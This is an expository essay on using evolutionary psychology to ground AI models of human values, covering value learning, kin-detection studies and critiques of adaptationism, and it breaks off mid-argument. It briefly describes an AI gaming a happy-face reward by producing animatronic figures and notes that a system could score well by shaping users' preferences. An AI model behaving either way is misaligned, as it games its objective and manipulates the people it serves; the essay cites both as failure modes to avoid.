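# Evolutionary explanations of the mind as a basis for models of human values

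## What would it mean to base a model of human values on evolution?

Evolutionary psychology explains features of the mind by how they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Sexual jealousy and the taste for sugar are stock examples. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. Some alignment researchers have proposed that an AI that has to learn what people value should start from an evolutionary account of why people came to value anything. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a good theory of human psychology, including human values, requires an understanding of evolutionary functions.

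Basing a model of human values on evolution can mean several things, and an argument that refutes one may not affect another. Distinguishing them requires some terms from machine learning and biology.

### Why an AI would need a model of values

Value learning is the project of building an AI that learns what people value and acts on it. Programmers could instead write the goal down, but written goals leave things out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then build an AI that produces as many of them as it can. The easiest way for the AI to score well is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny animatronic figures that look happy enough to trigger the recogniser. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.) Patches don't help much. If programmers forbid animatronics, the system moves on to the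 next easiest method, since it is still maximising the same count. Soares proposes specifying values indirectly, through training. Nobody can write down a rule for spotting a cat in a video, but programmers can train a system to spot cats, and perhaps they can train one to learn values too.

Three terms from this work sound alike but mean different things. The example of a hungry woman walking home in the rain with soup ingredients in her bag illustrates the differences.

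A reward function is the rule that assigns an agent its immediate rewards and punishments. Suppose a woman is going home in the rain to eat soup, and her reward is +10 for eating the soup and −1 for every ten minutes in the rain. A value function is the agent's estimate of future reward from a given state. At the bus stop, twenty minutes from home, her estimate is 10 − 2 = 8. At her front door it is 10, because she expects to eat the soup soon, even though she hasn't been rewarded yet. If there is a one-in-four chance that the gas is off and she will get no soup, the value of standing at the door drops to 7.5, while the reward for eating soup stays at 10.

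A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents a consistent set of preferences. Suppose a person prefers soup to a takeaway, and a takeaway to going to bed hungry. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 fit that ranking. They also imply that she would choose a certain takeaway over a coin toss between soup and nothing, because the toss has an expected value of only 5. An economist can construct such a function from her choices alone, without knowing why she makes them. Sotala considers this the concept's great strength in economics, but its weakness for anyone who wants to know what human values are.

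The weakness appears when someone tries to infer values from behaviour. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which an agent's behaviour would be best. But *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The woman may be hurrying home for the soup or for her daughter, and her route is the same either way. The paper's method starts from a list of named values and learns what each value means in a given setting and how heavily each agent weighs it. The paper tests this method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on roads modelled on Shanghai's. Copying people would avoid the problem, but *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best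 match human performance, whereas an AI that knew what people cared about could do better for them than they do for themselves.

A record of choices also contains no information about situations that have not come up. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run from one. Sotala gives a legal example. American law used to give landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. To predict whether landowners would mind, one had to know why they wanted control of the air as well as that they claimed it.

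A record of people's choices is sometimes misleading. In a test called "Less Is More", a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and end up with two, although they understand the rule. Someone who took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Whoever records the choices can also influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while dealing with AI systems, so a system could score well by shaping what its users come to want.

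### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Most papers on AI value alignment don't explain what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016–24 that cite them, and kept 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two of the team read each paper against a list of questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. Only about one in eleven names the people whose values are at issue.

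These figures need some care, partly because the sample was built around training on human feedback. That method usually fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then maximises it, so the sample was bound to be full of utility maximisation. The annotators also disagreed more than the text suggests. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for fifteen questions average about 70%. Two readers agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, which makes the reported 53% for "fixed" close to worthless. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement, and is consistent with other work. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also complains that researchers rarely deal with the difference between values and preferences. Its example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose annotators had to consider helpfulness,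 honesty and harmlessness before training reduced their feedback to a single reward signal.

So a theory of values is missing, but that is no reason to base one on evolution in particular. Smart and colleagues would base it on anthropology, and they see values as tied to specific cultural circumstances, which is close to the opposite starting point.

### Selection, adaptation and function

Natural selection happens whenever organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and some designs lead to more reproduction than others. The more successful designs spread. Biologists measure success by inclusive fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives, with relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. On average, a niece carries half as many of a person's genes as a child does, so helping one extra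 niece survive counts half as much as raising one extra child.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for some effect. According to Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, the trait recurs from generation to generation, and its genetic basis became established because the trait dealt with some stable feature of past environments better than the alternatives that existed at the time. A by-product is something selection did not favour in itself but which comes along with something it did. For example, selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, and their thumping is a by-product. Tooby and Cosmides add a third category, random effects.

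Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about the past, as Symons (1990) insists in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. Counting offspring today can even be misleading. For example, even if fever fights infection, the people with the highest fevers may have fewer children because they were the sickest to begin with.

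The word "function" can also refer to either the past or the present. A trait's evolutionary function is the past effect that caused selection to favour it. Its causal role is what it does now within the system it belongs to, whatever its history. The two coincide for the heart but may differ for a desire. For example, the wish for other people's good opinion may have spread because it kept our ancestors on good terms with those they depended on. In a novelist today, its causal role may be to motivate her to finish her book. A model of her that contained only the evolutionary function would omit this role.

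Biologists usually divide questions about a trait into the four kinds that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out in 1963. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) groups these into two proximate questions, about how the trait works and how it develops in an individual, and two evolutionary questions, about why the species has it.

| Question | Kind | Asked about fever |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Proximate | What detects the relevant cues, and what adjusts body temperature? |
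| Ontogeny | Proximate | How do these mechanisms develop in an individual? |
| Adaptive significance | Evolutionary | How does the capacity for fever give a selective advantage? |
| Phylogeny | Evolutionary | What is the evolutionary history of the mechanisms? |

The four answers are compatible, and *Through Time and Across Traits* repeats Tinbergen's point that many apparent disagreements disappear once the parties notice they are answering different questions. This matters for explaining values. A father gets up at three in the morning because his daughter is crying and he loves her. He also gets up because, over many generations, parents who did so left more descendants. The evolutionary answer doesn't imply that his real motive is to spread his genes.

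### Carrying out adaptations without pursuing fitness

Even if selection rewards only the spread of genes, it need not produce creatures that want to spread their genes. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by describing organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than" fitness-maximisers, a slogan quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Organisms carry out the routines that selection built into them, whether or not those routines still spread genes.

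Contraception is the usual example. For most of human history, people who wanted sex had children as a result, so the desire for sex spread. Contraceptives prevent the children but leave the desire unchanged. Soares observes that people who learn what sex was "for" do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made humans but feel no inclination to adopt its standard. Tooby and Cosmides mention the North American Hutterites, a religious community whose families averaged more than ten children. A population of fitness-maximisers would have studied the Hutterites' methods closely, but hardly anyone took an interest.

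Selection would not make fitness a goal because fitness lies in the future, and no animal can observe it when it acts. Animals can detect things like sweetness, warmth or a familiar face. Selection can favour creatures that find these things rewarding, if those things were correlated with fitness often enough in the past.

Tooby and Cosmides also argue, more ambitiously, that an all-purpose fitness-maximiser is impossible in principle. Every decision rule depends on cues, and the same cue can go with different outcomes in different environments. Among our ancestors, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so a rule like "lose sexual interest in whoever you grew up with" prevented incest. In Israeli kibbutzim, children grew up together in small groups and lacked sexual interest in one another even though they were unrelated. A rule meant to work in every possible environment could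 not rely on any cue, so its choices would be random.

The argument from impossibility rules out a device that works in all conceivable environments, but not a person who understands the present one and tries to leave as many descendants as possible. Tooby and Cosmides answer that planning needs goals too, and that the cues which define those goals come from the past. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how human minds happen to work, and people's use of contraception supports it better than the argument from impossibility does.

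It is unclear whether falling fertility shows that people fail to maximise fitness. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women could have five to seven children over a lifetime for much of human history, but fertility in societies going through the modern transition falls below replacement level within one or two generations. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers think small families may still be adaptive, because parents who have fewer children can equip each of them better. The evidence for this is mixed. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* describes a study of men in New Mexico in the early 1990s, which found that children from larger families had less education and income, but found no sign that the men's family sizes maximised fitness.

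Even if small families turned out to be the best way of leaving descendants, parents would have chosen them because they cared about their children's prospects or their own careers, not because they wanted more great-grandchildren. A model that assumed people's only goal was to spread their genes would be wrong about what they want, even where it predicted their behaviour correctly. Selection left people with a large, untidy collection of desires, some of which no longer have the effects they were selected for because conditions have changed.

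### Four jobs that "grounding" might mean

Basing a model of human values on evolution could mean four different things, and the example of sexual jealousy shows how much they differ. The example assumes, for the sake of argument, that Tooby and Cosmides are right that jealousy is an adaptation to the threat of a partner's infidelity.

The least demanding use of an evolutionary explanation is to suggest what people might value. For example, a designer who reads an evolutionary explanation of jealousy might add a partner's fidelity to the list of things an AI should ask people about. The explanation could be false and still be useful, because the designer would use people's answers to decide what stays on the list.

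An evolutionary account has to meet a higher standard if it is used to constrain what an AI infers from behaviour. Suppose an AI observes a man reading his wife's messages. He may be jealous, worried about hidden debts, or planning a surprise party, and each motive fits what the AI has seen. An evolutionary account could help by indicating which motives are more probable before the AI observes him. It would have to be right often enough to improve the AI's predictions about people living now.

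A model could instead use evolution to define values, so that a value is whatever stands in the right relation to our evolved psychology. Sotala's definition, on which values are concepts that abstract over situations in which we have previously received rewards, is of this kind. Such a definition has to do more than predict behaviour. The jealous man may be ashamed of his jealousy and wish to be rid of it. An AI could then predict his snooping perfectly and still be wrong to count it among his values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that aligns with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that the differences between them are significant. Knowing how jealousy evolved does not settle which of these the AI should serve.

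Using evolution to justify the target would mean claiming that an AI ought to respect the man's jealousy because it evolved. No amount of evidence about our ancestors shows that his wife should put up with having her messages read. An evolutionary origin may even count against a value. Dale and Saad say in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that any solution to the alignment problem has to address this possibility.

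An evolutionary account can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. For example, someone who thinks evolution justifies nothing can still use it to guess what a stranger is afraid of.

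## How do evolutionary psychologists infer what a mental trait is for?

An evolutionary account of jealousy or parental love can guide a model of values only if there is good reason to believe it. The best-known method for reaching such accounts is a kind of reverse engineering. Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine can often work out what its parts do by guessing what problem its builder had in mind. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, propose studying the mind the same way, with natural selection in place of the builder. Their procedure goes roughly like this:

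1. Name an adaptive problem: a condition that our ancestors kept meeting over many generations, and that a suitable trait could have turned to reproductive advantage.
2. Work out what information was available for solving the problem, and what a device would have to do with that information (a "task analysis").
3. Predict the features of a mechanism that would do the job well.
4. Look for those features in living people, and check whether some other explanation accounts for them equally well.

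For example, hunters often come home with nothing, and pooling food evens out the bad days. But pooling only works if the shortfalls come from bad luck rather than laziness, because otherwise the hard workers end up feeding the idle. So a well-designed mind should be more willing to share foods that depend on luck. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, share meat and honey, which are found largely by luck, across the whole band. They keep gathered vegetables, which depend mostly on effort, within the family. This pattern fits the prediction, but sensible people could have arrived at the same custom by talking it over, which is why the fourth step matters.

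Tooby and Cosmides argue that we know a great deal about our ancestors, including that they nursed their young, bled when wounded, lived among venomous snakes and carried harmful mutations. They are answering the common objection that nobody knows what problems our ancestors faced, because behaviour doesn't fossilise. The ancestral environment of an adaptation is the set of past conditions under which selection favoured it, so it differs from one adaptation to the next. Daylight has been much the same for the hundreds of millions of years that eyes have been evolving, while the conditions that favoured human fathers who feed their children are probably less than two million years old. Scholars disagree about how far claims about such conditions can be confirmed.

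### What counts as evidence of design

Tooby and Cosmides count a trait as an adaptation if it has many features that suit it improbably well to an ancestral problem, if chance is unlikely to have produced them, and if they are not better explained as a by-product of something else. Similar reasoning shows that a coffee mug is for hot drinks. It is watertight, doesn't melt, insulates, holds about as much as a person wants to drink, and has a handle that stays cool. People also keep pencils in mugs, but a pencil holder needs no handle and needn't be watertight, so only the hot-drink explanation accounts for all the features together. Bat sonar easily meets the standard for an adaptation. For example, bats raise their pulse rate when they close in on small moving prey, and sonar is useless for most other purposes, such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

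Calling a trait a by-product also requires evidence. The researcher has to identify an adaptation and show how the trait follows from it. Reading is plausibly a by-product, because children pick up speech without lessons but have to be taught to read, and some cultures have no writing.

Researchers can start from a trait and ask what problem it solves, or start from a problem and predict a trait that would solve it. Starting from the trait is legitimate, as when zoologists who already knew that bats navigate in the dark worked out what the sonar was for. But this is also how researchers most easily fool themselves, because they are fitting a story to facts they already have. Starting from the problem is riskier for theorists, since they may not find the mechanism they predicted. Tooby and Cosmides give sibling detection as their example of a mechanism found this way.

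### Two reasons to know who one's siblings are

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when *rb > c*, a condition now known as Hamilton's rule. Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, *c* is the number the helper loses by giving it, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of a given gene of the helper's through recent shared ancestry. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4.

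The rule follows from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a rare gene makes its bearer share food with a brother in lean years. As a result, the bearer has one child fewer and the brother has three more. Each child of the bearer would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, so the sharing loses half a copy. The brother has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and passes it to each child with probability 1/2, so his three extra children carry 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 copies on average. This is more than the half copy lost, so the gene spreads. With a half-brother the gain would be only 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 copies, and the gene would die out. So someone who could tell full brothers from half-brothers, and both from neighbours, would leave more copies of their genes than someone who treated them all alike.

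The other reason is inbreeding. Everyone carries some damaged genes that do no harm as long as the matching gene from the other parent works. Suppose a woman carries one that has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 in the population. Her child with an unrelated man has a 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,000, chance of getting two damaged copies. If the father is her full brother, the chance is 1 in 8, because he has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and each parent has a 1/2 chance of passing it on. *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation* (Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that each person carries at least one or two "lethal equivalents", sets of damaged genes that would together prevent reproduction if both copies were faulty. With two of these, the expected loss from mating with a full sibling is 2 × 1/8, or a quarter of the children.

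Actual figures are at least as bad. A 1971 study by Seemanova compared children women had with close relatives to children the same women had with unrelated men. Among the children fathered by relatives, 54% died or had a severe mental handicap or congenital disorder, compared with 8.7% of the others.

### What a sibling detector would need

Nobody can see relatedness, so a mechanism for detecting siblings has to rely on cues. A child can't learn by trial and error which cues work, because checking a cue would require already knowing who the siblings are. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, conclude that selection must have built the core cues into the mechanism. (How genes could do that is a separate problem.)

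In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) doubt that it would have been enough for parents to tell children who their siblings are. Kinship terms don't always match genetic relatedness. "Aunt", for example, covers both a father's sister and his brother's wife. A mother's genetic interests can also differ from her children's. A woman with two sons by one man and a daughter by another is equally related to all three, so selection favours her encouraging them to treat each other alike, but each son's relatedness to his brother is 1/2 and to his half-sister only 1/4. This is a decent argument against relying on words alone, but it doesn't show that people would ignore what they are told, and the data suggest that they don't.

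For our ancestors, the best cue that a child was their sibling was probably seeing their own mother care for it as a newborn, since a baby she breastfed was almost certainly hers. Lieberman and colleagues call this cue "maternal perinatal association" (the newborn cue, for short). Children can't use it to identify older siblings, who were babies before they were born. For them, the number of years they lived with another child during childhood is a reasonable substitute, since parents kept their children near them.

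This predicts that people who lack the newborn cue will be more generous towards the sibling, and more averse to incest, the more years the two lived together. In people who have the cue, generosity and aversion should both be high, and the years should matter little or not at all.

### The 2007 study

Lieberman and colleagues tested this by giving questionnaires to more than 600 people, many of them students in California. Participants reported how long they had lived with each sibling up to the age of 18. The researchers counted a person as having the newborn cue if the person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that the two shared a biological mother, but they did not ask what the person had actually seen.

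For altruism, participants reported how many favours they had done the sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. For moral opposition to incest, they ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including consensual sex between a brother and sister and marriage between them. Participants also reported, on two measures, how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. One of these measures covered only men, because nearly all the women gave the highest possible answer.

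The correlations below are between years lived together and each measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Sibling pairs (cue absent / present) | Correlation, cue absent | Correlation, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 185 / 102 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 47 / 27 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, rated (men) | 156 / 90 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
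| Disgust, ranked | 114 / 129 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

The results largely fit the prediction. Years of living together had an effect only when the newborn cue was missing. People without the cue needed 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the level of those with it. The weakest result, for moral opposition, is based on 74 people. In that case, the test of whether the cue changes the effect of years together gave *p* = 0.12, too high to rule out chance.

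Lieberman and colleagues also argue that a single internal quantity, a "kinship index", underlies both the generosity and the aversion, since the same cues affect both in the same way. The inference is sensible, but two separate mechanisms that weighted the cues the same way would produce the same results.

### Ruling out other explanations

Lieberman and colleagues found that years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling predicted moral opposition to incest, but years with a same-sex sibling did not (a correlation of −0.01, among 30 people). If the link arose because children who live together for longer might come from more stable or more religious families, years with any sibling should have predicted opposition. Years together also did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general.

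Another check found that years spent living with a sibling didn't predict harsher judgements of unrelated acts such as robbery or selling cocaine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants were ranking the acts, so anyone who moved incest up the list had to move something else down. A further complication is that years with a sibling also predicted condemnation of sex between mother and son. The paper attributes this to people who live longer with their siblings also living longer with their mothers.

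The most interesting rival explanation is that people are kind to siblings, and averse to sex with them, because they know who their siblings are. Step-siblings and adoptive siblings allow a test of this. Among people with such an older sibling, years together still predicted altruism (0.38, from 22 pairs) and men's disgust (0.47, from 16 pairs). But the samples are tiny, and the paper uses one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Neither result would reach the 5% threshold on the more usual two-tailed test.

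In the larger sample of younger siblings, belief about relatedness had no detectable effect on aversion to incest after controlling for years together. For altruism, belief had an independent correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for years together. So the paper's general claim that years together matter more than belief holds for incest aversion but not for altruism.

A later study of women, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, reports that years lived with a sister predicted disgust and moral judgement, while years lived with a brother did not. This is the reverse of the 2007 pattern. The paper suggests an evolutionary reason, that a sister risks more than a brother if incest leads to pregnancy, but notes that the sample was small and that the test stories may have biased the answers. The explanation could be right, but it came after the result.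 The danger of reasoning from trait to problem is that evolutionary theory can be used to explain both a finding and its opposite, as it has been here.

### Kibbutz marriages and later tests

The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891, long before evolutionary psychology, that growing up together dulls attraction. This is now known as the Westermarck effect. For decades the main evidence came from marriage records. Kibbutz children from the same group, for instance, seldom married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl as a future wife for their son, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than other couples.

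Leavitt (1990) and Shor and Simchai (2009), among others, have challenged this evidence. It leaves room for doubt because the records show only who married whom, and attraction has to be inferred from that. Kibbutz members might have avoided their peers because a romance within such a close group would have been awkward. The Taiwanese marriages are harder to explain this way, because the families wanted them, but a girl given away as a baby could have had an unhappy marriage for many other reasons.

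More direct measures give some support. Sznycer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Belgian women imagined sexual acts with their brothers while electrodes recorded the activity of their facial muscles. The longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the stronger the disgust response in her face.

Researchers also disagree about timing. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that men without the newborn cue were more averse to sibling incest if they and their sister were less than about three years apart, and took this as support for a sensitive period in early childhood. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together was generally a better predictor than the age at which living together began. But the two measures are so closely correlated (up to −0.92) that these data can't really separate them.

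For altruism, the broadest test is by Sznycer and colleagues, who used two samples from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. Without the newborn cue, the correlation between years together and altruism ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 in five of the samples. It was only 0.19 in Argentina, but the questionnaire there had a single question about helping, and the average answer was 8.57 out of 9, which left little room for a correlation to appear. With the cue, no sample showed a reliable relationship.

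This is a good replication, but its first California sample may overlap with the 2007 altruism sample, because the two have the same age range, average age and spread of ages. The villagers in Dominica mostly farm for subsistence and live among kin, but the island has had centuries of European influence. The paper accepts that shared culture could explain some of the similarity.

The most revealing figures concern half-siblings. The table shows average altruism towards younger siblings, on a scale where 0 is roughly the sample average.

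| Younger sibling | Relatedness | California (first sample) and Belgium | California (second sample) and Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Half, same mother | 1/4 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Half, same father | 1/4 | −0.35 | −0.49 |
| Step | 0 | −0.56 | −0.67 |

If people followed Hamilton's rule exactly, they would treat both kinds of half-sibling the same, midway between full siblings and step-siblings. Instead, they treated maternal half-siblings like full siblings. They treated paternal half-siblings much like step-siblings, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The newborn cue was present for nearly all the maternal half-siblings and none of the paternal ones. People seem to respond to a cue that used to indicate relatedness, even when they know the actual relationship.

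### From cues to the weight on another person's welfare

The sibling studies can be turned into a small quantitative model. For the Hawaiian sample, the coefficients that Sznycer and colleagues report give:

- without the newborn cue: altruism = −0.93 + 0.07 × years together
- with the newborn cue: altruism = 0.58 − 0.02 × years together

A person without the cue scores −0.58 after living with a sibling for five years and 0.12 after fifteen. A person with the cue scores 0.48 after five years and 0.28 after fifteen. The lines cross at about 17 years, within the range from the 2007 study.

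Tooby and colleagues propose that the kinship index helps determine the welfare trade-off ratio, which is the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare relative to their own. A person helps if their own loss is less than the ratio times the other person's gain. They take something for themselves if their own gain is greater than the ratio times the other person's loss.

Suppose Ana's ratio is 0.5 for her brother and 0.1 for her flatmate. An early drive to the airport would leave her 4 units worse off and her passenger 10 units better off. She would drive her brother, because 4 is less than 0.5 × 10, but not her flatmate, because 4 is more than 0.1 × 10. She may still eat the last slice of cake rather than give it to her brother if it is worth 3 units to her and 5 to him, because 3 is more than 0.5 × 5.

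If you replace the ratio with *r*, the rule for helping becomes Hamilton's rule. But Hamilton's rule measures costs and benefits in numbers of descendants, while the ratio is supposed to be a quantity in Ana's head that weighs costs and benefits as she sees them. The ratio also depends on more than kinship. Tooby and colleagues, for example, treat anger as a way of bargaining for a higher ratio from someone else. The sibling studies did not measure the ratio, though willingness to donate a kidney is presumably a sign that it is high.

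### What the model captures about values

Even in this rough form, the model predicts that a woman will probably do more for the stepbrother she grew up with than for a paternal half-brother she met at twenty. A list of human values that included "people care about their siblings" would miss this difference. An AI that knew her childhood history could start with a better guess. This is useful partly because she might not be able to explain the difference herself. Tooby and colleagues doubt that any particular feeling corresponds to the kinship index. If they are right, she notices only the wish to help or the disgust.

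The guess would still be loose, because a correlation of 0.41 means that years together account for about 17% of the variation in altruism among people without the newborn cue. The aversion to sibling incest isn't universal either. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings are more common perpetrators of sexual abuse within families than fathers or stepfathers.

The model also specifies only how much a brother's welfare counts, not what is good for him. It gives moral views no function of their own. Lieberman and colleagues regard the condemnation of incest between other people as a by-product of the aversion to committing it oneself. On this account, someone who sincerely believes that such incest is wrong holds a moral value that selection never favoured for its own sake.

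People can reject the inclinations the model predicts, like the man who is ashamed of his jealousy. A man may decide that the half-brother he met at thirty deserves as much from him as the brother he grew up with, and then find that he has to make an effort to treat them equally.

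## Can claims about ancestral function be confirmed?

The sibling studies tested a prediction that could easily have failed, but most evolutionary explanations of the mind have weaker evidence. Some critics go further and argue that evidence about living people can never establish what a mental trait did for our ancestors. If they are right, a model of human values shouldn't rely on any such explanation, including the one for sibling detection.

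### By-products and convenient stories

The best-known criticism comes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979). *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Where two of these arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Mounting a dome on arches always creates spandrels, and the artists made use of them by filling them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them.

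Gould and Lewontin think biologists often mistake a trait's use for the reason it evolved. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it stand up, but that doesn't explain why they were tiny. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in the growth of the head and hind legs. Desires could also be side effects. Some evolutionary psychologists think that music is a by-product of language. If so, selection never favoured a love of music for its own sake, but people who love music value it no less.

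Selection can also fail to produce a trait that would have been useful. If a new mutation gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of *s*, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2*s*. With an advantage of 1%, about 98 out of 100 such mutations die out by chance. The same mutation may occur again, but the fact that a trait would have benefited our ancestors is still weak evidence that they had it.

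Gould and Lewontin also complain that biologists accept adaptive explanations merely because they are plausible. One of their examples is a 1976 study in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and were aggressive to their mates. The next two times, they attacked the dummy less and showed almost no aggression to their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father the chicks.

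But the males may just have learnt that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing the dummy to a new male after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. Morton's team then suggested that replacement females were scarcer in that species, which would make both results fit evolutionary theory.

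This criticism of the bluebird research is fair, but researchers can avoid the practice it describes. Gould and Lewontin say they would object much less if a failed test could lead biologists to reject an adaptive explanation. Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* with examples of evolutionary psychologists rejecting adaptive explanations after failed tests.

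Their best example is the ovulatory shift hypothesis. It proposes that women look for a reliable long-term partner but can also gain "good genes" from other men, so they should be more attracted to masculine, symmetrical or dominant men on fertile days. Early studies found such shifts. In 2014, one meta-analysis of 134 effects from 50 studies found small shifts in what women wanted from short-term partners, while another, of 58 studies, found no significant shift towards the supposed signs of good genes. A later study followed 584 women, measured their hormones, and found no link between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. Another study used urine tests to identify fertile days in 157 women. Men in general seemed more attractive to them on those days, but the increase was no larger for masculine men. By 2023, some of the hypothesis's originators had conceded that the early claims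 were probably too bold.

Tests are much better at refuting evolutionary hypotheses than at confirming them. A hypothesis about what a mechanism evolved for fails if the mechanism doesn't exist. But finding the mechanism doesn't show that selection produced it for the proposed reason, because people may have acquired it in some other way. Costello and colleagues accept that a psychological experiment can't settle this by itself, so they ask for several kinds of evidence.

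The habit of replacing one adaptive story with another persists in another of their examples. E. O. Wilson suggested in 1975 that genes associated with male homosexuality could persist if gay men helped their relatives raise more children. By Hamilton's rule, a man who forgoes two children would have to add at least four nieces or nephews to make up for them. Studies have found no effect close to that size. In several industrialised countries, gay men report investing no more in their relatives' children than straight men do, although some studies in Samoa and Mexico found that males attracted to men were more generous uncles. According to Costello and colleagues, the leading explanation is now a different evolutionary hypothesis, that the relevant genes increase the fitness of female relatives.

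Such a replacement is fine if it makes predictions that could also fail. This one does, since researchers can count the children of gay men's female relatives. Morton's explanation of the bluebirds would likewise have been respectable if the team had then counted the unmated females.

### What a defender of adaptationism need not claim

Defenders of adaptationism don't have to believe that selection explains everything. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three positions:

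- Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and ubiquitous, with few constraints on what it can produce, so that selection alone is largely enough to predict and explain how organisms evolve.
- Explanatory adaptationism is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. This could be true even if selection were rare.
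- Methodological adaptationism is the advice to study organisms by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these implies another. For example, if most genetic change at the molecular level were due to chance, that would count against empirical adaptationism, but Richard Dawkins could still say that selection explains the interesting exceptions, such as eyes. A biologist might also still find it useful to look for good design first, because departures from it reveal what other factors shaped a trait.

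Someone can think the mind contains a sibling detector without thinking that most mental traits are adaptations. The general claim would also give little support to any particular hypothesis, because even if selection had shaped nine out of ten mental traits, sexual jealousy could be one of the exceptions.

The advice to look for adaptations doesn't confirm particular hypotheses either. It can suggest what people might value, but only particular hypotheses that predict well can constrain what an AI infers from behaviour. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that evolutionary psychologists are closest to explanatory adaptationism, and that this makes their approach a poor way to organise research on human behaviour. That may be right, but the criticism is about which questions researchers ask, and some of their answers could still be correct.

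### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith has a more radical objection. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) she argues that evolutionary psychologists lack the means to justify their central claims, however carefully they work. She calls the difficulty the matching problem and gives a shorter account of it in ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020). The argument goes roughly like this:

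1. To explain a present mental mechanism by its evolutionary function, researchers must show that our ancestors had a mechanism of the same kind.
2. They must show that the present mechanism descends from the ancestral one, and that it has the same function because of that descent.
3. They must show that selection favoured the ancestral mechanism for performing that function.
4. Evolutionary psychologists have no methods that can show these things.
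5. Therefore they can't justify their explanations.

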